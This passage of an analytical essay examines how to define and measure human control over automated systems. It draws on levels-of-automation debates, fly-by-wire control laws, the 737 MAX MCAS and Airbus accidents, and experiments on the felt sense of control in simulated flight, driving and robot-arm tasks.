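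According to Scharre and Horowitz, these three dimensions are independent. A land mine and a toaster both use simple switches and need no operator once they are active, but their risks are very different. An algorithm can also become more sophisticated at one task without taking over other tasks from people.

If complexity and the need for human input are independent, every combination of them should be possible. The table below gives an example of each.

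| | Follows every input from its operator | Acts with no human input once active |
|---|---|---|
| Simple algorithm | Remote-controlled toy car | Land mine |
| Complex algorithm | Prosthetic hand that responds to muscle signals | Drone that plans and flies its own mission |

In some prosthetic hands, sensors on the forearm pick up electrical signals from the muscles, and a program trained on the wearer's patterns infers the intended movement. The wearer decides on every grip. When the program makes a mistake, the hand may open at the wrong moment, and the wearer loses some control over it. A more accurate program would restore that control, even if it were more complex.

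The toy car and the mission drone fit an algorithm-based definition, but the hand and the mine don't. If sophistication alone determined the level of control, the wearer would have less control over the hand than a soldier has over a mine after walking away from it.

A simple rule can have unpredictable results when it operates in a place that nobody controls. Someone could defend the definition by pointing out that the soldier knows exactly how much pressure sets off the mine, but the soldier still doesn't know who will step on it. A mine that could tell a tank from a child, or that switched itself off after a month, would need a more sophisticated mechanism, and it would be more likely to do only what the soldier intended.

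All four combinations are possible, but they aren't equally common. A machine needs complex software to drive through a busy city without help, so on public roads, sophistication and a lack of human input will often go together. The complexity of a vehicle's software is therefore enough for a reasonable guess about how much its user does, though that guess would be wrong for an airport shuttle.

### Are levels the wrong tool?

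Matthew Johnson (not the Johnson who proposed the LHCA), Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich object to levels of any kind. In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), they argue that levels draw attention to which tasks the person or the machine performs and hide how the two depend on each other. In their approach, designers ask whether each partner can observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it.

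Two cars can both be at Level 3 yet give the driver very different chances of avoiding a crash when the system hands over control. A safe handover requires the system to alert the driver early enough and the driver to respond. One car might give four seconds' notice and another ten, or one might show the hazard on a screen while the other only sounds a buzzer.

The argument from complexity is partly right, because a complicated algorithm reduces control when the operator can no longer see what the machine is doing, foresee its next action or change it. A simple algorithm can have the same effect if the designer hides its state or leaves the operator no way to intervene.

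Lundberg and Johansson add that a single level of automation rarely fits a modern control room. Air traffic controllers may work with several automated systems that don't always communicate with one another, while older models seem to be based on one automated system at one level. Lundberg and Johansson propose charting the moments at which an operator can receive information, decide and act. In the Level 3 car, these would be the warning, the driver's choice of what to do and the first movement of the steering wheel or brake. If the driver needs five seconds to get from the warning to the movement but the car allows only four, the driver can't use the authority to take over in time.

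Supporters of levels of automation can reply that the choice of level measurably affects people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out.

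Performance improved most when the machine carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the selection of options reduced workload and improved people's awareness of the situation, but it improved performance only slightly. A designer could use such results to decide which job to leave with the operator. Endsley argued in a 2018 article that the level of automation remains a key part of designing autonomous systems.

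The experiment also partly supports the critics. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Knowing only that they shared the job would not have been enough to predict this, because the result depended on how they worked together.

SAE International makes a more modest case for its levels. It says they clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, and save time in discussion. A level can do this without describing everything about how a driver and a car interact, just as a driving licence category is useful without describing how well anyone drives.

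Designers still use levels in 2026. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on an uncrewed naval vessel, extends an eight-level scale from NASA. Among other additions, it names each level and states whether the person is in, on or out of the loop. The researchers designed three ways to divide the work between people and the vessel. People delegated tasks at a uniform level in one design and goals at a uniform level in another. The third used different levels for different stages of a decision.

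Experts in the field judged that the mixed design best matched operational, regulatory and technical realities. Their opinion doesn't establish that crews would perform better with it. But it favours the approach that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens took in 2000, which assigns levels of automation to the stages of a task, so a whole machine need not have a single level.

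## What does a pilot perceive when a computer moves the control surfaces?

Engineers judge the software that moves a fly-by-wire aircraft's control surfaces, however elaborate, largely by how the aircraft responds to the pilot's inputs. If a pilot can't tell two aircraft apart, they treat the two as equivalent, even if the software is very different. This is the best engineering support for an operator-based definition of control. But in several accidents, the software did something the pilots didn't notice or didn't know it could do.

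### What the stick commands

A control law is the rule that determines what a stick movement commands. The table compares four laws for pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose.

| Control law | What the pilot commands by holding the stick back a fixed distance | What the aircraft does after the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A fixed elevator angle | Tends to return to the speed for which the pilot trimmed it |
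| Rate command | A steady rate of pitch | Holds the pitch angle it has reached |
| C* ("C star") | A mixture of pitch rate and load factor | Roughly holds its climb or descent |
| C*U | The same mixture at first, and a change of speed in the longer run | Returns to a reference speed that the pilot has chosen |

Under direct law, the stick sets the angle of the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tail, much as it would if a cable connected them. If a conventional aircraft slows below its trimmed speed, the nose drops and the aircraft speeds up again. A pilot who wants to fly slower must keep pulling, so the force on the stick indicates the speed.

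Airbus airliners use C* for most of the flight. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, give the original definition from the 1960s:

C* = Δn + (V/g) × q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat (how much heavier the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight), q is the pitch rate in radians per second, g is the acceleration of gravity and V is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. A pitch rate of 1 degree per second adds about 0.22 to C*. In a steady pull-up at 240 knots, that pitch rate also raises the load factor by about 0.22, so the two terms are equal. The pitch-rate term is larger than the load-factor term below that speed and smaller above it.

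The formula began as a theory that pilots pay attention mainly to pitch rate when flying slowly and to load factor when flying fast. Niedermeier and Lambregts note that engineers have long rejected it as a test of good handling, because a pilot can't vary the two quantities independently. Airbus nevertheless made the stick command a mixture of the two, with a weighting that changes with speed.

C* makes it easier to hold a climb or descent, but the pilot no longer feels a change of speed through the stick. If the engines give too little thrust, the algorithm holds the flight path while the aircraft slows, and the stick stays centred. Pilots therefore usually let automatic thrust hold the speed, and Airbus added protections at the limits of safe flight. Near a stall, the stick commands the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, instead of C*. Pulling the stick all the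 way back then gives the largest angle the software allows. When the aircraft flies too fast, the software raises the nose and overrides a pilot who is pushing it down.

Boeing's C*U law, on the 777 and 787, restores a link between the control column and speed. The trim switches, which on older aircraft move the horizontal stabilizer (the small wing at the tail), now set a reference speed, and the software moves the stabilizer. Simulator studies have not established which law is better. In one 1998 study, most pilots liked not having to trim, but some said trimming for speed kept them involved.

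A pilot who perceives the aircraft correctly can still misjudge how much control input it needs. In a 2010 study at the German aerospace centre, DLR, pilots flew an Airbus A330 simulator through the turbulent wake of another aircraft. Many, especially those with little fly-by-wire experience, made the disturbance worse with strong, abrupt stick movements. The algorithm was already correcting the bank angle, and the pilots were adding a second correction.

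### Judging a complex aircraft by a simple one

An exact description of a fly-by-wire aircraft has to include the airframe, sensors, filters and actuators, but pilots experience only their combined response. AGARD's *Advances in Flying Qualities* (1988), a set of lectures from NATO's aerospace research group, therefore recommends matching the whole aircraft to a low-order equivalent system, a much simpler model that responds in nearly the same way.

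To find a simple model for pitch, engineers measure or calculate how the nose responds as the stick moves back and forth, first slowly and then faster. At each frequency they record the size of the response and how far it lags behind the stick. They then adjust the model's few numbers until it matches this record over the frequencies that matter to a pilot. These numbers include a natural frequency (how fast the nose bobs after a disturbance), a damping ratio (how quickly the bobbing dies away) and a delay. Engineers can compare them with the values that pilots found acceptable in earlier aircraft. *A Survey of Handling Qualities Criteria and Their Applications* (Peahl, Kolkailah and Sandlin, 1986) applied this method and several alternatives to flight data from aircraft that included an F-8 with digital fly-by-wire.

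The match can be imperfect because pilots don't notice small differences. Engineers find the limit by adding extra dynamics to an aircraft's response and asking pilots whether it feels different. The results give an envelope of maximum unnoticed added dynamics, which shows how much the size and timing of the response can change at each frequency before pilots notice. If the aircraft's responses under two control algorithms differ by less than this, a definition based on the pilot's perception would give both algorithms the same level of human control.

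*Manual Control Adaptation to Variations in Short-Period Natural Frequency and Damping* (Fasiello, Lu and colleagues, 2019) tested how well such judgements match what people do. Fifteen students and staff, three of them licensed pilots, used a sidestick to correct the pitch of a simulated Cessna Citation. They flew 15 versions of the aircraft, one for each combination of five natural frequencies and three damping ratios. After each version, they flew the original again and rated the difference from 0 (none) to 3 (completely different).

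One of the 15 versions was the original itself, so its correct rating was 0, but most participants rated it higher. Only the five versions with reduced damping were rated significantly differently from the original.

When Fasiello and colleagues raised the damping ratio from 0.5 to 0.8, participants steered over 20 percent more strongly in response to an error of a given size, and their tracking errors fell by about 5 percent. Yet their ratings did not reliably distinguish these versions from the original. Experienced test pilots might have noticed the change, but the experiment shows that a change can affect operators even when they cannot reliably report it.

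### Software that feels like delay

Pilots also adapt to the aircraft in ways that engineers can predict. In one of the AGARD lectures, Duane McRuer presents the crossover model, which describes pilot and aircraft together. It applies when a pilot is continuously correcting an error, such as keeping the wings level in turbulence. Pilots differ in how they move the stick in different aircraft, but they adjust so that the combination behaves in nearly the same way:

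rate of correction = ω × (error τ seconds ago)

The crossover frequency, ω, measures how tightly the pilot corrects errors, and τ is the total delay. With ω at 3 radians per second and τ at 0.25 seconds, an error of 2 degrees produces a correction of 6 degrees per second a quarter of a second later. The pilot and aircraft together can counter disturbances much slower than the crossover frequency, but can do little about faster ones.

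A higher crossover frequency gives tighter control until the corrections come too late. Suppose the aircraft rocks from side to side. If the pilot's correction arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, it pushes the aircraft further in the direction it is already going, and the rocking continues or grows. The phase margin is how far the loop is from this point at the crossover frequency. A quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, is already gone because the pilot is correcting a rate, which takes time to build up into an angle. Delay uses up more:

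phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × ω × τ

At 3 radians per second, a delay of 0.25 seconds adds 43 degrees of phase lag and leaves a margin of 47 degrees. If the control algorithm adds another 0.1 seconds, the margin falls to 30 degrees. AGARD gives about 40 degrees as the margin at which oscillations die away well, so the added delay takes the pilot from a comfortable margin to a poor one. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides give a typical human delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds.

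Software can feel delayed to a pilot even if it contains no literal pause. Two smoothing filters, each with a time constant of 0.05 seconds, together shift the response at 3 radians per second by 17.1 degrees and weaken it by only 2 percent. A pure delay of 0.1 seconds shifts it by 17.2 degrees. A pilot would have almost no way to tell the filters from the delay, or either of them from a slow actuator. The pilot therefore perceives much of the software's complexity as delay, and programs of very different sizes can feel the same.

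Pilots can restore the lost margin by correcting more gently. With a delay of 0.35 seconds, lowering the crossover frequency from 3 to about 2.1 radians per second brings the margin back to 47 degrees. The aircraft is then stable, but the pilot can't hold it as precisely in turbulence. The pilot therefore has less control, even though the stick may command the same thing as before.

Software can also shorten the delay. When an aircraft is slow to respond, pilots have to anticipate, reacting to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. McRuer reports that this lengthens their reaction time. An algorithm that makes the aircraft respond promptly reduces the need to anticipate, and may remove more delay than its filters add.

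The model describes only continuous correction. McRuer notes that skilled people also carry out practised movements without waiting to see an error, as when a pilot starts a familiar turn. The model also does not cover software that acts only in an emergency or after a sensor fails. A pilot might fly for years without feeling such software.

### Helicopters in the NASA simulator

Engineers can also test control algorithms on whole missions. Berger, Mansur and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Control System Augmentation Level on Pilot Workload and Effectiveness*, compared four simulated helicopters in a large moving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Two had full-authority fly-by-wire, in which the algorithm can move the main actuators through their whole range. The other two had partial-authority systems like those on older military helicopters. In these, a mechanical link lets the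 pilot command the whole range, but the computer's fast corrections are limited to roughly 10 or 20 percent of it.

Six US Army pilots with 1,400 to 5,000 hours of experience flew two scouting missions of about ten minutes each. Four of them were experimental test pilots. In the first mission, set around Camp Dawson in West Virginia, they flew along a river valley, partly in fog, hovered behind terrain and rose or moved sideways to release small drones. In the second, set in California's Ojai Valley, they followed a road at 100 knots, looked for trucks and released a drone for each one they found. They had to stay below 150 feet in both missions. Every 30 seconds they rated their workload from 1 to 5 with buttons above the flight display.

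| Average result | Full authority | Partial authority |
|---|---|---|
| Camp Dawson: seconds above 150 feet | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Camp Dawson: seconds spent hovering | 45.2 | 62.3 |
| Camp Dawson: workload during flight (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.30 |
| Ojai Valley: seconds more than 5 knots off 100 knots | 6.7 | 37.2 |
| Ojai Valley: seconds above 150 feet | 28.9 | 57.6 |
| Ojai Valley: targets for which pilots released a drone | 83% | 78% |
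| Ojai Valley: workload during flight (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 2.97 |

Across both missions, workload during flight was 12 percent lower with full authority, and the pilots' ratings of their own effectiveness were 35 percent better. The largest difference was in holding speed, which the full-authority systems could do automatically. One pilot described the speed hold as "set it and forget it". Another said that the partial-authority version of the same helicopter allowed similar performance but took more work to fly.

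The pilots kept the aircraft closer to the heights and speeds they wanted when the algorithm could do more. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable algorithm with more authority leaves the pilot with less control. The pilots did give up some detail in their inputs, because a pilot using speed hold no longer makes every small correction.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Only three of the six pilots flew both systems on versions of the same winged helicopter. The other three flew the full-authority system on a helicopter with two rotors on one shaft and a pusher propeller, then the partial-authority system on a conventional helicopter, so the airframe changed along with the software. All six also flew the full-authority system first, although Berger and colleagues point out that this order should have favored the partial-authority system, because the pilots had more practice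 by then.

Measurements of the pilots' brain activity were also mixed. At Camp Dawson, a measure of mental engagement was lower with full authority, in line with the workload ratings. In the Ojai Valley it was higher, although the pilots rated their workload lower. Berger and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have been concentrating on an unfamiliar way of flying, because the stick commanded an angle instead of a rate in that mode. They may also have concentrated harder because they were flying more precisely.

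### MCAS and the trim switch

The Boeing 737 MAX was designed to fly like earlier 737s, and its pilots still move the elevators through cables and hydraulics. But software can also move the horizontal stabilizer while a pilot is flying by hand. Part of this software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), improves pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack, according to the Technical Advisory Board (2020), a panel that reviewed Boeing's redesign.

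Boeing added MCAS, an algorithm, to make the aircraft respond to a pilot as the rules required. A passage quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, states that the design might have failed the requirements for manoeuvring without such help. An international panel of regulators examined the original certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

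Two 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed soon after take-off in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how MCAS contributed. It took its reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor. When that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilots countered with the electric trim switch on the control column. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

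Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. After several commands, the stabilizer could be so far out of place that the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the elevators alone. Their control columns still worked, but the algorithm had taken away most of their influence on the aircraft's path by moving the stabilizer.

The trim switch therefore had two effects. It let the pilot bring the nose up, and releasing it allowed MCAS to act again. Before the Lion Air crash, the flight crew manual did not explain MCAS, so pilots had no reason to expect the second effect. An operator-based scale would have had trouble detecting the problem because the aircraft required ordinary inputs from its pilots.

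MCAS fits an algorithm-based definition just as poorly. The faulty part was a simple rule that compared one reading with a threshold and moved one surface by a set amount. Boeing's corrected software is more complex but leaves the pilot with more control. It compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading rises steeply, and stops before the pilot runs out of elevator movement.

### Strasbourg and the wrong kind of descent

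On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain while descending towards Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. French investigators found that the aircraft had been descending far too steeply. They concluded that the crew had most likely entered an angle of descent while the autopilot was set to accept a rate of descent, but they could not completely rule out a fault in the control panel.

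Pilots entered both kinds of target with the same knob and switched between them with a button. In angle mode, the panel showed a descent of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". In rate mode, it shortened a descent of 3,300 feet per minute to "-33". At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times as fast, and at that ground speed its angle is about 12 degrees.

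This is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. The autopilot followed its instruction accurately, and the crew had as much authority as they thought they had. They could have changed the descent at any moment, but they misunderstood what their input commanded. This error can't show up in the LHCA, because both modes require the pilot to enter a value to hold and so belong at the same level.

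Software can also change the mode without an instruction from the pilot. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe an Airbus A340 that was cruising at 36,000 feet over the North Atlantic in 2000 when turbulence triggered its stall protection. The software began holding the angle of attack and commanded high thrust, so the aircraft climbed at up to 6,000 feet per minute. It passed through the altitude of a nearby A330 and reached 38,400 feet. The pilots gave no stick input for 18 seconds. A slight push on the stick would have restored normal control, but no sound or message indicated that the protection was active.

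In 2008, an A320 crashed near Perpignan during a test of its low-speed protection. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen in position. The software compared all three, rejected the one that still worked and did not activate the protection. As the aircraft slowed, automatic trim moved the stabilizer to its nose-up limit. After the stall, the flight controls switched to direct law and the automatic trim stopped. The pilots pushed the stick fully forward, but the nose rose from 8 to 58 degrees because the elevators could not overcome the stabilizer and the engines' thrust. The crew never trimmed by hand, although the display showed an instruction to do so.

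### Are these faults of training and display?

A defender of the operator-based definition can reply that the pilots in these cases had been badly informed. If training and displays had given them a correct picture of the aircraft, what they perceived would have matched what they controlled.

The reply is persuasive for Strasbourg. The control algorithm worked as intended, but the display made two very different descents look alike. Airbus later changed the panel to show the rate of descent with all four digits, so that "-3300" could hardly be mistaken for an angle. The A340's climb was also partly a display problem, because the crew could have stopped it with a small movement if they had known what the software was doing.

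Some facts about MCAS also support the defender. The FAA found that the warning for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* records that Boeing rejected a light to show when MCAS was active. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reports that even the FAA had not received full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down. Indonesian investigators found that a different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash and stopped it by switching off the electric trim.

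But information alone did not prevent the second crash. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to use a revised procedure for unwanted stabilizer movement. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed four months later. Recorded data from both flights showed that the crews could not cope with the stabilizer movement and warnings caused by one failed sensor.

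Besides better training, the FAA then required Boeing to change the software so that safety after a stabilizer failure would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures. The FAA applied the same principle to a different, extremely unlikely computer failure, and Boeing added a monitor that detects and shuts off wrong commands. A pilot may understand a system perfectly and still have too little time to overcome it, and no display can make up for elevators that are too weak to counter the stabilizer. *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*, a separate regulatory review, likewise examined both the interface with the pilot and the whole flight control system.

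Perpignan also shows that pilots may misperceive a situation even when the display is correct. The screen displayed an instruction to trim by hand, but French investigators concluded that the crew's habit of relying on automatic trim made it hard to return to manual trimming. In 2009, another A330 stalled over the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors. The copilot kept commanding the nose up even though a stall warning sounded, but several other warnings were sounding too, so adding one more might not have helped.

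Fly-by-wire is still worthwhile despite these accidents. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations from 1993 to 2008, which killed 848 people. None of the accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. The crashes at Perpignan and over the Atlantic came soon after that count, and in both, sensor faults had disabled the protection.

The defender's reply also changes the definition it is meant to save. If a pilot has control only when training and displays have taught them what the software will do, then feeling in command isn't enough, because the pilot's beliefs must also be correct. The 737 MAX shows that the pilot's inputs must also be strong enough and early enough to change the outcome.

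Niedermeier and Lambregts propose simplifying the control laws to make the first condition easier to meet. Hand flying and the autopilot would share one basic law, in which the stick changes the flight path and the aircraft holds the new path when the pilot lets go. Pilots would then have fewer modes to tell apart. Niedermeier and Lambregts also recommend that automatic trim stop well before a stall, so that a pilot who pushes the stick forward still has enough elevator to lower the nose.

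## Does feeling in control show that one is in control?

People who feel in control of a machine often do influence it. But experiments have also produced the feeling in people with very little influence and weakened it in people with a great deal. The feeling depends heavily on whether the machine does what the person wanted, and an algorithm can make that happen while ignoring most of the person's input. This is a problem for any definition that sets the level of human control by what the operator feels.

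### Two ways to measure the feeling

The simplest way to measure felt control is to ask people, after they use a machine, to rate how much control they felt they had, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) point out that such ratings are easy to bias. People who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to give each one a different rating, even if they felt equally in control in all of them. Researchers also word the question differently. Some ask whether people felt they had caused an event, while others ask whether an object was under their control or whether their control was sufficient. A person could answer these questions differently about the same drive.

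Intentional binding measures the feeling of control indirectly, without asking people about it. When people act voluntarily and their act has an effect, the interval between the two seems shorter to them than it was. In the original procedure, a person watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and reports where it was when they pressed a key or when they heard a tone. Researchers compare these reports with reports from trials in which the press or the tone came alone. Suppose the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds, and the person places the press 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. The perceived interval is then 190 milliseconds. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary. In a simpler version, people estimate how long the interval lasted.

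Binding is less open to bias than a rating, because people judge time rather than themselves. But Wen and colleagues describe it as very noisy, so researchers need many trials to see a difference between conditions. It agreed with ratings in some experiments but not in others. This may be because binding reflects how closely people connect a cause with its effect, while a rating also includes their expectations and inferences. The method also needs a delay between an act and its effect. A car that responded to the steering wheel after a delay would be unpleasant to drive, so binding is of little use for studying drivers.

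### Where the feeling follows the facts

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a simple flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying skill watched an aircraft on a map. The aircraft needed a new heading when another one blocked its path. In the first of four autopilot settings, the person chose the heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to start the turn. The computer took over the choice in the second setting, the choice and the dialling in the third, and all three steps in the fourth. A message then reported whether the turn had solved the problem, and the person estimated how long the message had taken to appear.

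On both measures, people felt less in control with each step of automation. Their estimates of the delay grew longer, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker binding, and they gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre. The final button press was the same in the first three settings, so the feeling must have depended partly on what people had done before it. In the third setting, as at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, nothing happened until the person pressed the button. People could still refuse the computer's heading, but they felt less responsible for the turn than when they had chosen the heading themselves.

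The binding results are less consistent than the ratings. The actual delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, and the level of automation made no significant difference at 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that varies with the task. In the fourth setting, people pressed nothing and estimated the delay from a green light, so they were not judging the interval between their own act and its effect.

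This experiment also made it easy for people's feeling of control to match their actual control. The work was divided into separate steps, and everyone could see which ones they had performed, so a person who had done nothing could give a low rating without any special sense of control.

The division of work is harder to see in shared control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm towards an object. A computer mixed their command with its own:

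executed direction = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The person steered alone when α was 0, and the robot chose the direction when α was 1, although the arm still moved only while the person used the joystick. People rated statements such as that the arm had moved as if it were obeying their will. Their ratings fell as α rose, even though the arm took a shorter path to the object.

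Collier and colleagues propose estimating how much control a person feels during use from the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. Suppose the two commands are equally strong and point 60 degrees apart. The arm then moves 14 degrees away from the person's command when α is 0.25, 30 degrees when α is 0.5, and 46 degrees when α is 0.75. In the experiment, people whose commands differed more from the arm's movement tended to feel less in control.

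But the angle does not measure the person's influence. If the person happens to push in exactly the direction the robot has chosen, the angle is zero at every value of α. A person whose joystick had no effect on the direction could then feel that the arm was following their input perfectly.

People did not always want as much control as they could have. In a second part of the study, they could set α themselves with a dial. They steered alone in under 5 percent of trials and left nearly all the steering to the robot in about 20 percent. In more than half of the trials, α averaged about 0.5, though Collier and colleagues note that the dial's starting position of 0.5 may have influenced people.

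The kind of work a person hands over also matters. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a tool on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface. The job had two parts, moving the tool to the right place and pressing it down. The table gives median ratings on scales from 1 to 21.

| Who positions the tool | Who presses it down | Person's felt autonomy | Person's felt competence |
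|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 18 |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | 16 |
| Robot | Robot, with the person ready to stop it | 4.5 | 19 |

People's sense of autonomy fell by 2 points when they handed over the pressing and by 14 points when they handed over the positioning. Mol and colleagues suggest that positioning directs the tool towards the goal, while pressing only adjusts how strongly the tool works once it is there.

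The ratings fit how much influence people had. The robot pressed only when the tool was almost touching the surface, so a person who positioned the tool also decided when the pressing started and stopped. A person who did only the pressing could change how fast the damage came off, but had to follow the robot's path. Mol and colleagues caution that their questionnaire is new and not yet fully validated, and that it asked about autonomy, which people may understand differently from control.

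Ratings of competence followed a different pattern. People felt about as competent when the robot did everything as when they did everything themselves, and they rated full automation about as useful and satisfying as doing the job by hand. So when operators say that working with a machine went well, they may not mean that they had any control over it.

### Help that people take for their own skill

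A computer can also make people feel more in control by ignoring some of their commands. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students pressed the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would have turned it away. Nobody told the students about this help, though they knew that the dot would sometimes be slow or out of their control.

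At the two longer delays, the students reached the square faster with help and felt more in control of the dot, even though the computer had discarded some of their commands. At the 100-millisecond delay, the help made no difference to their speed or sense of control, probably because they made few mistakes for it to correct.

The students had less influence with the computer's help than without it. If a student had changed their mind and steered for another corner, their steering would have had no effect. But they all wanted the dot to go to the square, so they had little reason to notice that they had lost influence.

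In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) varied the amount of help in smaller steps. Two groups of 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The researchers did not tell them that the computer reduced or increased the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. With 90 percent help, a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off appeared 10 pixels off.

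| Computer's help | Where a cursor that should be 100 pixels off appears | Felt control compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| −66% (hindrance) | 166 pixels off | Lower |
| −33% (hindrance) | 133 pixels off | No reliable difference |
| 33% | 67 pixels off | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels off | No reliable difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels off | No reliable difference |
| 95% | 5 pixels off | Lower |
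| 100% | On the centre | Lower |

In their summary, Ueda and colleagues say that felt control rose with automation and began to decline above 90 percent, but their detailed comparisons support a weaker claim. Felt control was reliably higher than the unassisted level only at 33 percent automation, and it stayed close to that level up to 90 percent. With 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small difference.

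At 90 percent help, moving the joystick had only a tenth of its usual effect on the cursor, yet people's ratings did not reliably show the loss. The program followed the same simple rule in every condition, so its sophistication cannot explain the ratings either.

The hindered trials show the opposite error. At −66 percent help, the same joystick movement shifted the cursor by 1.66 times the usual distance, so people had more influence over it than without help. But they felt less in control because the cursor strayed further from the target. Their ratings were not reliably different from those at 100 percent help, where the joystick did nothing.

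### Why help lowered felt control of the robot arm

The robot arm and cursor experiments seem to conflict. Increasing the machine's share steadily reduced felt control in one, but hardly changed it up to a share of 90 percent in the other. One difference is that Collier and colleagues explained the mixing to people and asked them which of two trials had more assistance, while Ueda and colleagues kept the help secret. But knowing about the help does not always remove its effect. According to the review by Wen and colleagues, another group repeated the dot experiment with people who knew about the help, and it still raised felt control.

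The machine's path may be a better explanation. Ueda's computer always moved the cursor towards the point the person was trying to reach at that moment, while Collier's robot took a straight line to the object, which might not have been the person's route. The review describes a similar contrast in a remotely operated construction machine. When a computer mixed the operator's movements with an ideal path, the work improved and operators felt about as much in control as in manual operation. Their sense of control fell sharply when the computer helped only with reaching the goal.

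People may also care about intermediate steps even when the end result is right. In Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016), *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, people learned that each of two finger movements produced a particular tone. Later, their movements also triggered a robot hand, which moved either the same finger or a different one. Binding was stronger for the expected tone than for the other tone only when the robot hand moved the matching finger.

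People don't always notice how they reach a result. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, asked people to draw straight lines on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line from a computer screen instead. In some trials the computer bent the line, so people had to move their hand at an angle to make it look straight. They made the right corrections without being aware of where their hand had actually gone.

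*Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation* reports a similar lack of awareness in a tracking task. When a computer rotated the effect of people's movements by 20 degrees, they made larger errors but did not notice the rotation. They did notice a rotation of 60 degrees. In the robot-arm study, most people could tell two trials apart when the robot's share differed by 0.2, but most called them equal when it differed by 0.1. An algorithm that makes only small changes to a person's movements may therefore take over part of the work without the person noticing.

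People can also underrate the influence they have. In the dot experiment, students felt much less in control when the dot responded after 700 milliseconds than after 100, even when the computer carried out every command. The delay made the dot harder to steer, but each key press still turned it by 10 degrees. Wen and colleagues add in their review that the mere presence of another person or a robot can make people who have full control feel less in control.

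### Machines that seem to understand

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drivers who feel in control react quickly when the car does something wrong. This was part of an attempt to measure whether automated cars respond to human reasons and leave somebody responsible. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road while the computer held the speed at 50 km/h and helped to steer. In every automated drive, the computer's path led without warning towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to steer away to avoid a crash.

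Drivers used two kinds of assistance. In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the computer steered until the driver applied a small force to the wheel, and then the driver had full control.

Slower reactions were associated with a stronger feeling of sufficient control, after allowing for the kind of assistance, which is the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. Complacency is one explanation, since drivers who feel secure may watch the road less carefully. But complacency alone would not predict that drivers both reported more control and reacted faster with haptic shared control than with traded control. George and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a driver who reacts late feels more in control because they have to make a larger correction.

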